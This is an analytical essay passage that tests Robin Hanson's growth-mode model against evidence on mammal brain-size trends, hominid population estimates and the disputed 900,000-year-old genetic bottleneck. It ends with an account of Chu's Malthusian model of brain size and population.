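The best evidence of a driven trend in brain size comes from a few groups of mammals. Venditti and colleagues found that in primates, carnivores and rodents, the species whose ancestors had changed most also ended up with the largest brains for their bodies. The pattern was strongest in primates, and they did not find it in the other mammals. In primates, brain mass increased along more than 80 per cent of the branches of the family tree, and body mass along fewer than 65 per cent. The researchers inferred these histories from living species, so they would miss a group that evolved large brains and then died out.

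Extinction alone can also raise the average. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the recent wave of large-mammal extinctions. After allowing for body mass and kinship, they found that species with larger brains were more likely to have survived.

Small brains are still common. Brain sizes in living mammals range from less than 0.1 g in a pygmy shrew to up to 9,200 g in sperm whales, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. That is a spread of more than 16 doublings, as many as Hanson counts for the whole history of animals.

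### Hanson's view of the maximum

Hanson took a position on this before he published any growth modes. In January 1997, members of a mailing list were discussing Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist who argued that chance could account for the rise of complex life. When one member objected that brains had grown markedly over time, Hanson replied that the largest brain had been growing, as had the largest body, but that he saw no more evidence of a "local tendency" in brains than in bodies.

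Hanson explained the term the next day. There is a local tendency towards larger species if, for a species of a given typical mass at some date, the middle of the range of species at a later date is higher than that mass. He added that his own measure was "literally 'maximum'", and cited Russell's 1983 paper for the data. He later took the brain mode from the same paper, but here he used it as evidence about a maximum, just after denying any sign of a driven trend.

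Other members were not satisfied. Michael Lorrey thought body size mostly followed temperature, with larger animals in glacial periods. Curt Adams said land animals had not been getting larger for quite a while, which agrees with the plateau that Smith and colleagues later reported for mammals. Hanson answered that he meant the whole history of life, and that in a random walk a reversal of less than 100 million years "is nothing".

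That defence is reasonable for a random walk but works less well for a growth mode. A hundred million years is about three doublings of the brain mode and nearly a fifth of its 550 million years. If reversals that long count as noise, the record is too short to distinguish a constant doubling time from a changing one.

Hal Finney raised a different objection, arguing that a random-walk description still leaves a role for natural selection, because selection limits how fast each kind of change can happen. He was right that the two are compatible, since selection can shape every lineage in a passive trend as long as it favours larger brains in some and smaller brains in others.

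Hanson held the same view in his 2004 essay, which Finney reposted to a later mailing list (Finney 2004, *Robin Hanson*). He wrote that the typical animal's size was "largely unchanged" and that the largest animals had become larger because the variation among animals had greatly increased. The 150-fold rise in the mean size of marine genera counts against the claim about typical size. That claim holds up better for land mammals, whose most common size is still only about 40 g.

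### Compounding growth and the frontier

If the trend in brain size was largely passive, it resembles economic growth less than the word "exponential" suggests. An economy grows exponentially because its output is also an input. People use machines to build more machines, so a larger economy adds more each year. In the drift example, masses also change by multiplication, but only because each step is proportional to the animal's current size, and steps down are as common as steps up. A large brain in one lineage does not enlarge the brains of unrelated lineages, and the record for largest brain can pass from a land mammal to a whale without either having built on the other.

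Primates may be an exception. Venditti and colleagues suggest that escalating feedback between brain and behaviour could have helped sustain growth in relative brain size for more than 55 million years. That would be much closer to compounding. But the feedback is only a possible explanation so far, and 55 million years is a tenth of the period Hanson's row covers.

Hanson's idea of an enabling scale suggests a reply. For culture to begin, only one lineage needed a large enough brain, so the typical animal's brain size didn't matter. On this view, maximum brain size is the right thing to measure, whether drift, selection or rising oxygen increased it.

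The largest brain did not belong to the lineage that started the next mode. Fourteen million years before the hunter mode began, *Aulophyseter*'s brain was already well above the human average of 1.35 kg. Measuring brains relative to bodies does not solve this problem. *Argyrocetus*, a small whale from 23 million years ago, had a relative brain size of 3.0 on Jerison's scale, where an average living mammal scores about 1. That is close to the 3.1 of the early hominid *Australopithecus africanus*.

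Hanson excludes whales by also requiring a land animal with hands. The relevant quantity is then the largest brain among land animals with hands, which his 34-million-year figure does not measure. Brains could also have reached the required size at the same date by growing in bursts, so the need for a large enough brain gives no reason to expect the earlier doubling time of brain size to predict how fast hominid numbers grew afterwards.

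## Hominid numbers over two million years

In Hanson's hunter mode, hominid numbers double about every 224,000 years, from two million years ago until farming. At that rate, a population of 10,000 gains one person every 32 years. Real populations grow and shrink much faster, so the figure can only describe a slow rise in the number of people the land could support. Hanson intends it that way, predicting in his blog post *Testing My Growth Model* that "capacity" grew fairly smoothly through the whole forager era, with rare disasters that temporarily left some of it unused.

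### Three population estimates

Hanson took his oldest figure, about 10,000 people at two million BC, from a paper that the anthropologist John Hawks and three colleagues published in 2000. Hawks and his colleagues accepted an estimate from Weiss's *On the Number of Members of the Genus Homo* (1984) of about half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC. Hanson entered it at the midpoint, 750,000 BC. He took his third figure, about four million at 10,000 BC, from DeLong's series.

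The hominid population grew 400-fold over 1.99 million years, from 10,000 to four million. That is 8.64 doublings, or one every 230,000 years on average. The average doubling time was 221,000 years up to 750,000 BC and 247,000 years after that. The hunters' doubling time is also 230,000 years in Hanson's sum of four exponentials, and 224,000 years in his preferred model.

An exponential curve can pass through any two points, so only the middle estimate can test whether growth was steady. Hanson's data pass this test, since a curve drawn from his oldest figure to his latest gives 431,000 people at 750,000 BC, fairly close to the middle estimate of half a million. But that estimate, from Weiss, covers 500,000 years, during which the curve climbs from about 200,000 people to about 900,000. It agrees with the curve because Hanson placed it in the middle of that period. The table gives the doubling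 times that result from other choices.

| Change to Hanson's figures | Before the middle date | After the middle date | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 221,000 years | 247,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Half a million placed at 1,000,000 BC | 177,000 | 330,000 | 230,000 |
| Half a million placed at 500,000 BC | 266,000 | 163,000 | 230,000 |
| 125,000 people at 750,000 BC | 343,000 | 148,000 | 230,000 |
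| 1,000 people at two million BC | 139,000 | 247,000 | 166,000 |
| 100,000 people at two million BC | 538,000 | 247,000 | 374,000 |

The figure of 125,000 comes from the geneticist Henry Harpending and colleagues, who assumed a lower population density than Weiss did. The 2000 paper cites both. With Harpending's figure, the growth rate more than doubles partway through the hunter mode.

Weiss estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the areas where archaeologists had found sites by the population density of recent hunter-gatherers. Many other traditional estimates assumed long-run exponential growth, so they can't serve as evidence for it. Weiss also put the population of the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals and the earliest modern humans, at about 1.3 million, but Hanson did not use this figure. His curve passes 1.3 million at about 400,000 BC, roughly 100,000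 years before that period began.

A larger conflict appears in the totals that Weiss set out to calculate. He estimated that 56 billion people lived between the appearance of *Homo erectus* and farming. This agrees well with Hanson's curve, which adds up to about 1.3 trillion person-years, or an average life of 24 years for each person. But Weiss also counted 44 billion individuals between 4.5 million years ago and *Homo erectus*. If they lived 15 to 20 years on average, about 220,000 to 350,000 were alive at any one time. Growth from there to half a million at 750,000 BC takes about one doubling or less, which implies a doubling time of over a million years. Hanson's steady curve combines Weiss's middle figure with a starting population about twenty to thirty-five times smaller than Weiss's count implies.

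### Deevey's older figures

For dates before 10,000 BC, DeLong's series originally used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people at one million BC, a million at 300,000 BC and 3.34 million at 25,000 BC. The economist Michael Kremer had used them in 1993 for a population series that, as Coefficient Giving notes, went back a million years, and DeLong followed Kremer. Hanson (2000) dropped them as "forty year old speculations". That description was accurate, but Weiss's estimate also came from a single author and was 16 years old by then.

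| Period | Growth in Deevey's series | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 125,000 to 1 million | 233,000 years |
| 300,000 to 25,000 BC | 1 million to 3.34 million | 158,000 years |
| 25,000 to 10,000 BC | 3.34 million to 4 million | 58,000 years |
| Whole series | 125,000 to 4 million | 198,000 years |

With a doubling time of 198,000 years, growth would speed up by a factor of about 172 from brains to hunters and about 218 from hunters to farmers. These factors are closer together than Hanson's 152 and 246, but their average is almost the same. Extending Deevey's earliest growth rate back another million years would give about 6,400 people at two million BC, not far from Hanson's 10,000.

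In Deevey's series, the growth rate within the hunter mode rises fourfold. The last step is weak evidence, since it combines Deevey's figure with one from another source and an error of 20 per cent would remove it. Even without that step, the growth rate rises by about half at 300,000 BC. Deevey's figures fit a continuously accelerating curve better than a steady mode, and Hanson's replacement figures happen to remove the acceleration.

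### Effective population size and the figure of 10,000

Geneticists estimate the size of past populations from differences among the genomes of living people. This method gives the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation to chance as fast as the real one did. It is usually far below the head count because children do not breed, some adults have many more offspring than others, and local groups often die out and are replaced by a few newcomers.

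Fluctuations in population size lower the effective size further. Over many generations, the effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of each generation's size N, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of their 1/N values. A population of 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one has an ordinary average of 90,100 but a harmonic mean of about 9,200.

Lynn Jorde, a geneticist at the University of Utah, told Scientific American that the effective population size of early human species about a million years ago was about 18,500, which the magazine converted to 55,500 people at most. Hanson's curve shows about 200,000 at that date. The magazine assumed three people for every effective breeder, but the real ratio could have been much higher if local groups often died out.

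Hanson writes that a wide range of genetic evidence suggested a population of about 10,000 at two million BC. The genetic estimates that Hawks and his colleagues reviewed were effective sizes averaged over a very long time, however, and their paper says there is no way to estimate directly, with any certainty, how many people lived just after the species began. What they did was test a model of steady exponential growth. For a population growing from N₀ to R times that size, the harmonic mean is

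H = N₀ × ln R / (1 − 1/R)

They reported a harmonic mean of about 64,000. The formula gives this figure for growth from 10,000 to six million, so 10,000 was apparently an assumed starting point rather than a measurement. Dividing by three gave an effective size of about 21,000, near the 17,500 that Harpending's team had estimated from a class of DNA insertions. They could not reject exponential growth because the two effective sizes were so close.

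The result is only weak evidence for exponential growth, because a constant population of 64,000 for two million years has the same harmonic mean, so the comparison cannot reject zero growth either. The paper concludes that the archaeological and fossil evidence makes simple exponential growth too crude to be an accurate account of population history. Hanson quoted the phrase about not rejecting exponential growth but left out this qualification. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* makes the more general point that any curve fits the data if the model is just that curve plus an unspecified error term.

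In 2000, Hawks and his colleagues argued that *Homo erectus* arose suddenly from a small, isolated group, partly because its body and brain seemed so much larger than those of its predecessors. Hawks has since revised this view. In *What do we know about the ancestry of Homo erectus*, he explains that newer fossil finds make the change look much less abrupt. Skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, for example, held brains no larger than those of the older-looking *Homo habilis*. He adds that later events mask most of what living people's genomes could preserve from two million years ago. These points weaken the case for a founding population of 10,000 but don't rule it out.

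### The disputed bottleneck

Hawks said in January 2000 that human numbers never fell to a low level again (Swanbrow 2000, *Study puts ‘Eve theory’ of human evolution to rest*). Several later genetic analyses give reasons to doubt this. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* assumed a single sudden fall in effective population size, from 100,000 to 10,000, and found that the genetic data fitted best if it happened about 980,000 years ago. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reconstructed effective sizes from 14 genomes and found that those of Khoisan, Yoruba, European and Asian people all declined between two million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by about 200,000 years ago. Hanson's curve rises more than ninetyfold during that decline.

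*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) made the strongest claim, using the genomes of 3,154 living people and a new method called FitCoal. The method counts how many genetic variants occur once in a sample, how many occur twice, and so on. Common variants tend to be older than rare ones, so these counts can be used to estimate population sizes at different times. FitCoal searches for the population history that makes the observed counts most likely. The paper found that the population of human ancestors had fallen to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed at about that number for 117,000 years.

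Science News' *Extreme cold may have nearly wiped out human ancestors 900,000 years ago* gives the team's estimate of 58,600 to 135,000 breeding individuals before the crash. According to Popular Science's *An ‘ancestral bottleneck’ took out nearly 99 percent of the human population*, the crash removed about 98.7 per cent of the ancestral population, which implies about 98,500 breeders before it.

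A bottleneck like this should have a strong genetic effect. In a randomly mating population of N breeders, two copies of a gene have a 1/(2N) chance of coming from the same copy in the previous generation. With N at 1,280 and generations of 25 years, about 84 per cent of pairs still separate when traced back to the end of the bottleneck would share an ancestor within it, compared with only about 2 per cent if N were 98,500.

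Such a crash would greatly change Hanson's curve. Assuming three people per breeder, the population before the crash would have been about 295,000, close to his figure for that date. It would then have fallen to about 3,800, wiping out more than six doublings, or 1.4 million years of growth at his rate. Growing from there to four million by 10,000 BC takes ten doublings in 800,000 years, or one every 80,000 years. Growth would have sped up by a factor of about 425 from brains to hunters and about 88 from hunters to farmers. Weiss's estimate of half a million people at 750,000 BC would also be too high, unless most of them were not our ancestors.

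Hawks's team could not have detected any of this from the long-term genetic average. A population of 98,500 breeders over two million years, except for 117,000 years at 1,280, has a harmonic mean of about 18,000. That is even closer to Harpending's 17,500 than the 21,000 from steady growth.

Other researchers doubted the bottleneck from the start. Ashton and Stringer (2023) noted in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?* that few fossils and archaeological sites survive from the period. In a passage quoted by Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, they argued that if humans were nevertheless widespread at the time, the crash either had limited effects on other human lineages or was brief. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Stephan Schiffels, a population geneticist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, was "extremely skeptical"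 that the team had allowed for the statistical uncertainty in such an analysis.

Two reanalyses then challenged the result itself. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, judged the bottleneck a likely statistical artefact. They pointed out that the signal appeared in African populations but not in others, which is odd for an event that happened long before living populations separated. They also concluded, in a passage quoted by IFLScience's *Did humans almost go extinct 900000 years ago*, that FitCoal's results tend to show a sharp bottleneck where none occurred. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, compared two models that treat our ancestors as one randomly mating population, and found that the model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than the one without it.

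The team behind FitCoal has since defended the claim. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that its researchers had simulated genomes from a population with a severe bottleneck. FitCoal detected the bottleneck, but mushi, a rival program used by critics, did not. The researchers also found no significant difference between the bottlenecks they inferred for African and non-African populations, which answers part of Deng's objection. But the critics' main complaint was that FitCoal detects bottlenecks that never happened, and simulating a population that had one doesn't test for that. On present evidence, the claim looks more likely to be wrong than right, though the debate continues.

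Cousins and Durvasula's comparison favours a history without the proposed bottleneck, but it does not test whether numbers grew at a constant rate. It therefore supports Hanson's account less than confirmation of the bottleneck would weaken it.

### Separated populations

All these estimates are harder to interpret if our ancestors lived in separate populations. Two copies of a gene in different populations can't have a common ancestor more recent than the split between the populations or, if they mixed later, the last time they mixed. Long separation therefore makes a population look larger in the genetic data even if the number of people stays the same. Hawks later simulated this problem because genomes from inside and outside Africa share a puzzling "wave" of larger effective size before about 100,000 years ago.

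*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* found that a model in which two ancestral lineages separated and later mixed fits human genomes better than a model of a single randomly mating population. One lineage went through a sharp bottleneck after the separation. The researchers caution that the real history was probably more complicated, with perhaps several splits and mixtures, and that they cannot tell which fossil species either lineage belonged to.

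On this model, a crash in one lineage may have had little effect on the total number of hominids, since the other lineage lived elsewhere. Total numbers could therefore have followed a steady curve. But the model also removes much of the evidence that could confirm such a curve, since a rise or fall in effective population size may reflect a change in who mated with whom rather than in total numbers.

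### Whose numbers count

According to Hawks, the hominid family tree has had several branches at every point since 3.5 million years ago. Genomes can help estimate the numbers only of branches that left living descendants. Ashton objected that a global crash did not fit the archaeology. The bottleneck's proponents replied, the Taipei Times reported, that hominids then living in Eurasia might not have been our ancestors. Even if they are right, there could still have been hundreds of thousands of hominids.

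Hanson had anticipated the problem in the 2004 essay that Finney reposted. He wrote that the human niche, meaning the number of human-like creatures the world could support, grew from about 10,000 to about four million. He added that our own ancestors might have multiplied faster than the niche grew, because groups "might kill off other groups to take over the niche". For example, if the niche held a million people throughout and one lineage grew from 10,000 to a million by replacing all the others, that lineage would double 6.6 times without any growth in the niche.

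The niche could have gone on growing through the bottleneck if only our ancestors crashed and other hominids kept or took over their land. The late Neanderthals are a later example of one group shrinking while another spread. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* found that their effective population size fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago, possibly as they disappeared. Modern humans were spreading through Europe in the same period, so total numbers need not have fallen.

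But the answer creates a problem for Hanson's starting figure. The 10,000 people at two million BC are the founders of one lineage, which lived alongside *Homo habilis* and other close relatives, whereas the four million at 10,000 BC include everybody. A count of the niche has to include every creature living in roughly the same way at both dates. If there were 100,000 of them at the start, the doubling time over the whole period is 374,000 years, and the speed-up from brain growth to growth in hunter numbers falls from a factor of 152 to about 91. Hanson could instead argue that only the new species had entered the human niche. That was easier to defend when *Homo erectus* seemed to have appeared suddenly with a new body and way of life. It is harder now that Hawks describes all these species as much alike.

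### The supposed revolution 50,000 years ago

Hanson also proposed a test of the hunter mode. Many archaeologists used to think that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and more varied tools became common. In *Why not the Neandertals?*, Wolpoff, Mannheim and colleagues question one version of this idea, that a genetic mutation in Africa less than 100,000 years ago led to modern language and its carriers then replaced other humans. A revolution on the scale of farming would split the forager era into two modes. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that no such revolution occurred and that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, reaching nearly the full farming rate about 5,000 years ago, much as it accelerated between 1600 and 1900.

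He found support in a report from the journal *Science*. It cited a 2000 paper in which the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks traced modern behaviour back some 300,000 years in Africa. It also described newer findings that hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that people at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had left many objects typical of much later sites.

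These finds are evidence against a sudden change in human abilities. They are weaker evidence about growth, because a small population can have elaborate tools and because the finds were already known when Hanson made the comparison. Spear points are also only indirect evidence about the supposed revolution, since the case for it relied heavily on art and burials.

The prediction does not match his own fitted model either. His CES formula joins hunting to farming with a power of 2.4, which makes the change sharp. The overall growth rate in the formula reaches twice the hunters' rate only in about 7900 BC, and is already nine-tenths of the full farming rate by about 3650 BC. A smooth acceleration that began 100,000 years ago would need a much lower power. The comparison with 1600 to 1900 does work as a proportion of doubling time, since 95,000 years is about 0.42 of a hunter doubling time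 and 300 years is about 0.33 of a farming one.

Genetic evidence for the same period suggests faster growth. O'Connell's *Genetics, archaeology, and Holocene hunter-gatherers* (1999) discusses an analysis of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, that found a series of sharp population expansions between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. The expansions perhaps began in Africa and spread across Asia before reaching Europe. At Hanson's rate, numbers would have risen by only about 17 per cent over those 50,000 years. The niche argument can explain some of this difference, since an expanding group may have been replacing others, but a group that spreads into empty land or finds more food on land it already occupies enlarges the niche.

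Archaeological evidence from particular regions also shows large swings in population. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that the number of Neanderthal tool assemblages fell and then recovered around the time that a single expanding lineage replaced most older ones, about 65,000 years ago. Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2019) used radiocarbon dates to track hunter-gatherer populations in Spain and Portugal in *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia*. They found exponential growth as the climate warmed near the end of the last ice age, and a bottleneck around the start of the present warm period.

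At Hanson's rate, a population grows by less than 1 per cent in 3,000 years, far too little to show up in radiocarbon dates. The growth in Iberia must have been many times faster, and the later bottleneck reversed at least part of it. Regional swings can cancel out, so they do not disprove a slow rise in the world's total. But Hanson had only two estimates of the total hominid population for the two million years before 10,000 BC, and archaeologists would need accurate estimates at many dates to distinguish a slow rise from the swings.

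## Whether brain size and population belong in one series

In Hanson's table, the brain row tracks the mass of one organ and the hunter row tracks the number of people. Even with perfect data for both, it would be unclear what we learn by dividing one doubling time by the other. Hanson puts the two rows together because of his idea of an enabling scale, which holds that brains had to reach a certain size before hominid numbers could begin their long rise.

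### Brains as a condition for culture

Hanson says more about the step from brains to hunters in *The Growth Groove Game*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He guesses that hominid numbers kept growing because new mental features made it easier to pass on useful behaviour through culture instead of genes. He writes that this "probably required big enough brains", and that language and large social groups helped but may not have been necessary.

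In the same post, Hanson weakens the parallel with farming. His 2004 essay had said that farming had to wait until hunters lived densely enough. But some gatherers at rich fisheries had long lived densely and moved little, so density could have triggered farming only if it had to pass a threshold those people never reached. Hanson suspects that domesticated plants and animals mattered instead because they carried innovations in a form worth sharing. Better seeds could open up a whole new territory, while better shoes helped only a little. If density did not trigger farming, the parallel can't support the case for a brain threshold.

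Hanson's one rule for guesses of this kind is that a feature that started a mode should have become prominent at about the time the mode began. Large brains fit this rule poorly, since an extinct sperm whale had a larger brain than the average human 14 million years before the hunter mode began. Elephants are harder to dismiss than whales because they live on land. African and Asian elephants both have brains of roughly 4 to 5 kg, and their lines separated more than five million years ago, so their common ancestor probably had a far larger brain than any hominid alive when the hunter mode began.

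Hanson's requirement of hands excludes elephants, although a trunk can do some of what a hand does. But he also requires a human-sized brain, which excludes the hominids he needs, because their brains were still smaller. *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy* (Chu, 2024) gives midpoints of 620 cm³ for *Homo habilis* and 800 cm³ for *Homo ergaster*, the species living in Africa around two million years ago, compared with 1,400 cm³ for modern humans. If there was a threshold, it was about half the modern brain size and applied only to animals with hands.

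Two brain sizes give a rough growth rate for animals with hands. Chu, an economist at the University of Macau, cites an estimate of about 250 cm³ for fossil apes of ten million years ago. Growth from that size to 620 cm³ in eight million years is 1.3 doublings, or one every six million years. At that rate, the speed-up to the hunter mode is about 27-fold instead of 152-fold. Two points cannot show that growth was steady, but the rate at least applies to the animals in Hanson's explanation.

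In his 2000 paper, Hanson also offers a version of the threshold based on chance, in which the number of opportunities to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. If each unit of size has a chance c per year of making the discovery, then the expected number of discoveries so far is

c × X × T / ln 2

where X is the present size of the economy and T is its doubling time. A transition becomes likely once this number approaches one. The timing is loose, since a span of nearly six doublings is needed to cover 90 per cent of the possible dates. For hunters that is 1.3 million years, and for brains it is 200 million.

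This version makes sense for people, because a larger population makes more attempts at anything. It makes much less sense for the largest brain, because when a bigger whale sets a new record for brain size, no more animals are trying out culture than before.

Hanson's graph of growth rates against output has the same difficulty. He suggests reading it as a staircase, where each faster mode becomes possible at a certain level of output. Brain growth can't be placed on this graph, because no amount of world product corresponds to a given brain size.

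### How the unit changes the speed-up

Suppose one quantity is a power of another:

Y = X^k

If X doubles every T years and Y is proportional to X^k, then X grows as 2^(t/T) and Y grows as 2^(kt/T), so Y doubles every T/k years. The doubling time therefore depends on whether X or Y is measured, even though the history is the same.

Among animals of the same shape, body mass is proportional to the cube of length, so an animal twice as long has eight times the mass. If encephalization stays constant, the two-thirds rule makes brain mass proportional to the square of length. The table applies these rules to the rates Hanson used for body mass and encephalization.

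| What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings in 550 million years | Speed-up to hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body length | 210 million years | 2.6 | 938 |
| Brain mass, constant encephalization | 105 million years | 5.2 | 469 |
| Body mass | 70 million years | 7.9 | 313 |
| Encephalization | 50 million years | 11 | 223 |
| Brain mass, as Hanson calculated it | 34 million years | 16 | 152 |

Every row describes the same period of animal evolution, using the same two rates. Hanson has a reason to prefer brain size to body length, since brains have more to do with culture. But he could equally have chosen encephalization, the number of nerve cells, or the area of the cortex, and each would have given a different factor.

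The step from hunters to farmers does not have this problem, because Hanson measures both modes by population. Raising population to some power k divides both doubling times by k and leaves their ratio at 246. In the 2000 table, only the step from brains to hunters is between two different quantities and so depends on the unit.

A measure of capability that applied to both animals and hominid populations would settle the choice. Suppose capability rises as the power p of brain size and as the power q of hominid numbers. The doubling times of capability are then 34 million years divided by p and 224,000 years divided by q, and the speed-up is

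152 × q/p

Hanson's factor is correct only if p equals q, meaning that doubling the largest brain adds as much capability as doubling the number of hominids. The speed-up is a factor of 51 if a brain doubling adds as much capability as three population doublings, and 456 if it adds a third as much as one.

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls world product a good measure of humanity's "overall influence/power" and says that animals slowly grew in their "range of capabilities". Influence or capability is the right kind of common measure, but he has no data on it for animals and uses brain size instead. Brain size may be a poor substitute even among hominids. The palaeoanthropologist Bernard Wood, quoted in Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, sees "no clear link between brain size and behavior".

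Archaeology offers more direct evidence of what hominids could do. *Through Time and Across Traits* presents brain volume alongside two other series, the greatest distance people carried raw materials and the size of their stone tools. Either might serve as a rough index of capability within the hunter mode, but not for the animals in the brain row, which left no tools.

### How fast hominid brains grew

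Hominid and animal brain sizes can be compared in the same unit. If hominid brains grew much faster than the brains of earlier animals, their growth might form a separate mode between the first two rows of Hanson's table.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years. He used endocranial volume, the space inside the braincase, because brains do not fossilise. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of volume rises by 0.416 per million years, which gives an average doubling time of 1.67 million years (ln 2 / 0.416). In the separate studies, he found slopes between 0.339 and 0.454, or doubling times of 2.0 to 1.5 million years.

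Inserting this mode splits the single step of 152 into a step of about 20 from animal brains to hominid brains and one of about 7.4 from hominid brains to hominid numbers. The steepest of the 14 slopes gives steps of 22 and 7, and the shallowest gives 17 and 9. A forecaster who accepts the extra mode would have two modest steps to learn from instead of one large one. Only the first step compares brain size with brain size, since the second still divides a doubling time for brains by one for people.

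Part of the step of 20 may come from the length of the periods being compared. Gingerich calculated the rate of change between every pair of dates in his series, 4,747 rates, and found that rates fall as the interval grows. Reversals cancel out over long intervals, so the net change per year is smaller. The rate would not depend on the interval in a steadily growing series. In a random walk it would be inversely proportional to the square root of the interval (a power of 0.5), and in these fossils it falls a little faster, with a power of 0.71.

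Hanson's 550 million years is 172 times as long as the fossil series. Rates measured over an interval that much longer would be about 13 times lower in a random walk, and about 39 times lower if the hominid pattern held throughout. The observed factor of 20 lies between the two, so a difference of this size could appear without any new mode of growth. This is a long extrapolation, from one lineage to a record held by many lineages, and it does not rule out a real acceleration.

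The rate over single generations does not look exceptional either, despite a widespread intuition, noted in *Evolving a Field*, that brain size evolved very quickly in the genus *Homo*. Gingerich estimates a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the median that biologists have measured in living species.

Researchers disagree about how steady the growth was. When Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, he found four phases. Brain size stayed roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. The doubling time of 1.67 million years is an average across all four phases. He warns that the result depends on the length of the periods, because longer ones make the growth look steadier and shorter ones make it look more as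 if there was no lasting change.

In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues fitted six models of brain size to fossils between 3.2 and 0.5 million years old. A gradual increase fitted best by far, even though some of the other models included long periods without change. They attributed 64 or 88 per cent of the increase to growth within lineages, depending on how many species they recognised, and the rest to larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones disappearing.

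Brain size may still have grown in short bursts, even though the curve looks gradual. Du and colleagues calculated that steady natural selection of typical strength would make brains 1.2 times larger every 300,000 years, doubling their size every 1.1 million years. Growth within lineages was slower than that in every period but one. They therefore suspect that episodes of selection alternated with periods of little or no directed change, too quickly for the fossils to show.

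In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues used 285 skulls and also adjusted for body mass. They ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, species labels and family trees. They found that relative brain size grew over time within species, but found no separate trend over time between species. Growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals, so they reject the idea of one constant, low-level pressure towards larger brains.

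*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports accelerating growth relative to body size, although the preferred model only narrowly outperformed one with acceleration but no overall direction. Gradual growth within species is therefore compatible with a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* makes a more basic objection, that palaeoanthropologists have been too attached to the idea of a single, steadily changing lineage. On that view, a line fitted through fossils from several species may not describe growth in any real lineage.

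### A mode inside another mode

Timing is the main obstacle to counting hominid brain growth as a separate mode. Both of Gingerich's growth phases fall inside the hunter mode, and brains grew almost not at all in the million years before it. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which covers 193 fossils, likewise reports only a very slow increase until about two million years ago. On Hanson's dates, then, hominid brain size and population began to rise together.

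Overlap in time alone would not rule out putting brain size and population in one series. Hanson thinks farming populations grew exponentially for several thousand years among hunters before farming became dominant. But farmers and hunters can be added to give a total number of people, so there is a date when farmers began to contribute more to that total than hunters did. Brain volume and population can't be added together, so there is no date when one overtook the other.

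Multiplying average brain size by population gives the total mass of hominid brains. At Hanson's rate for population and Gingerich's rate for brain volume, that total doubled about every 197,000 years, with larger brains accounting for only 12 per cent of its growth rate. The comparable measure for earlier animals would be the total mass of all their brains, which could have grown quite differently from the size of the largest brain.

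The proposed mode also spans very few doublings. At Gingerich's average rate, brain volume doubled 1.9 times in 3.2 million years, and *Through Time and Across Traits* puts the growth from early *Homo* to late *Homo sapiens* at roughly one doubling. Hanson's completed modes lasted between 7.6 and 16 doublings. Using the earlier growth from fossil apes to *Homo habilis* would avoid the overlap and split the 152-fold step into steps of about 5.6 and 27, but that growth amounts to only 1.3 doublings. It makes more sense to treat hominid brain growth as part of the hunter mode, and perhaps as one of its causes.

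### Chu's model of brains and population

Chu tries to explain brain size and population with a single mechanism. In the model, families live on a fixed area of land and differ in brain size, b. A larger brain lets a family produce more food, but it also uses more energy, so each member needs more food to survive. The number of children per adult is

n = (γ/ρ) × (y − κ(b))

where y is food per head, κ(b) is the amount needed for subsistence, ρ is the cost of raising a child and γ is how strongly parents prefer children to their own consumption. As the population grows, each person has less land and food per head falls. Growth stops at

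N* = Z × [γ θ(b) l^α / (ρ + γ κ(b))]^(1/(1−α))

Here Z is the area of land, θ(b) is productivity in hunting and gathering, l is the labour each person supplies, and α measures how much output depends on labour as opposed to land. Families with the brain size that supports the largest population eventually replace the others.

For the calculations, Chu assumes that productivity is 1 + Ab and that subsistence needs grow with the square of b. The number A stands for how much stone tools, fire and similar discoveries reward a larger brain. The best brain size is then

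b* = −1/A + √(1/A² + m)

where m combines the costs of children and of brain tissue with the preference for children. Better tools make a larger brain worthwhile, up to a limit of √m.

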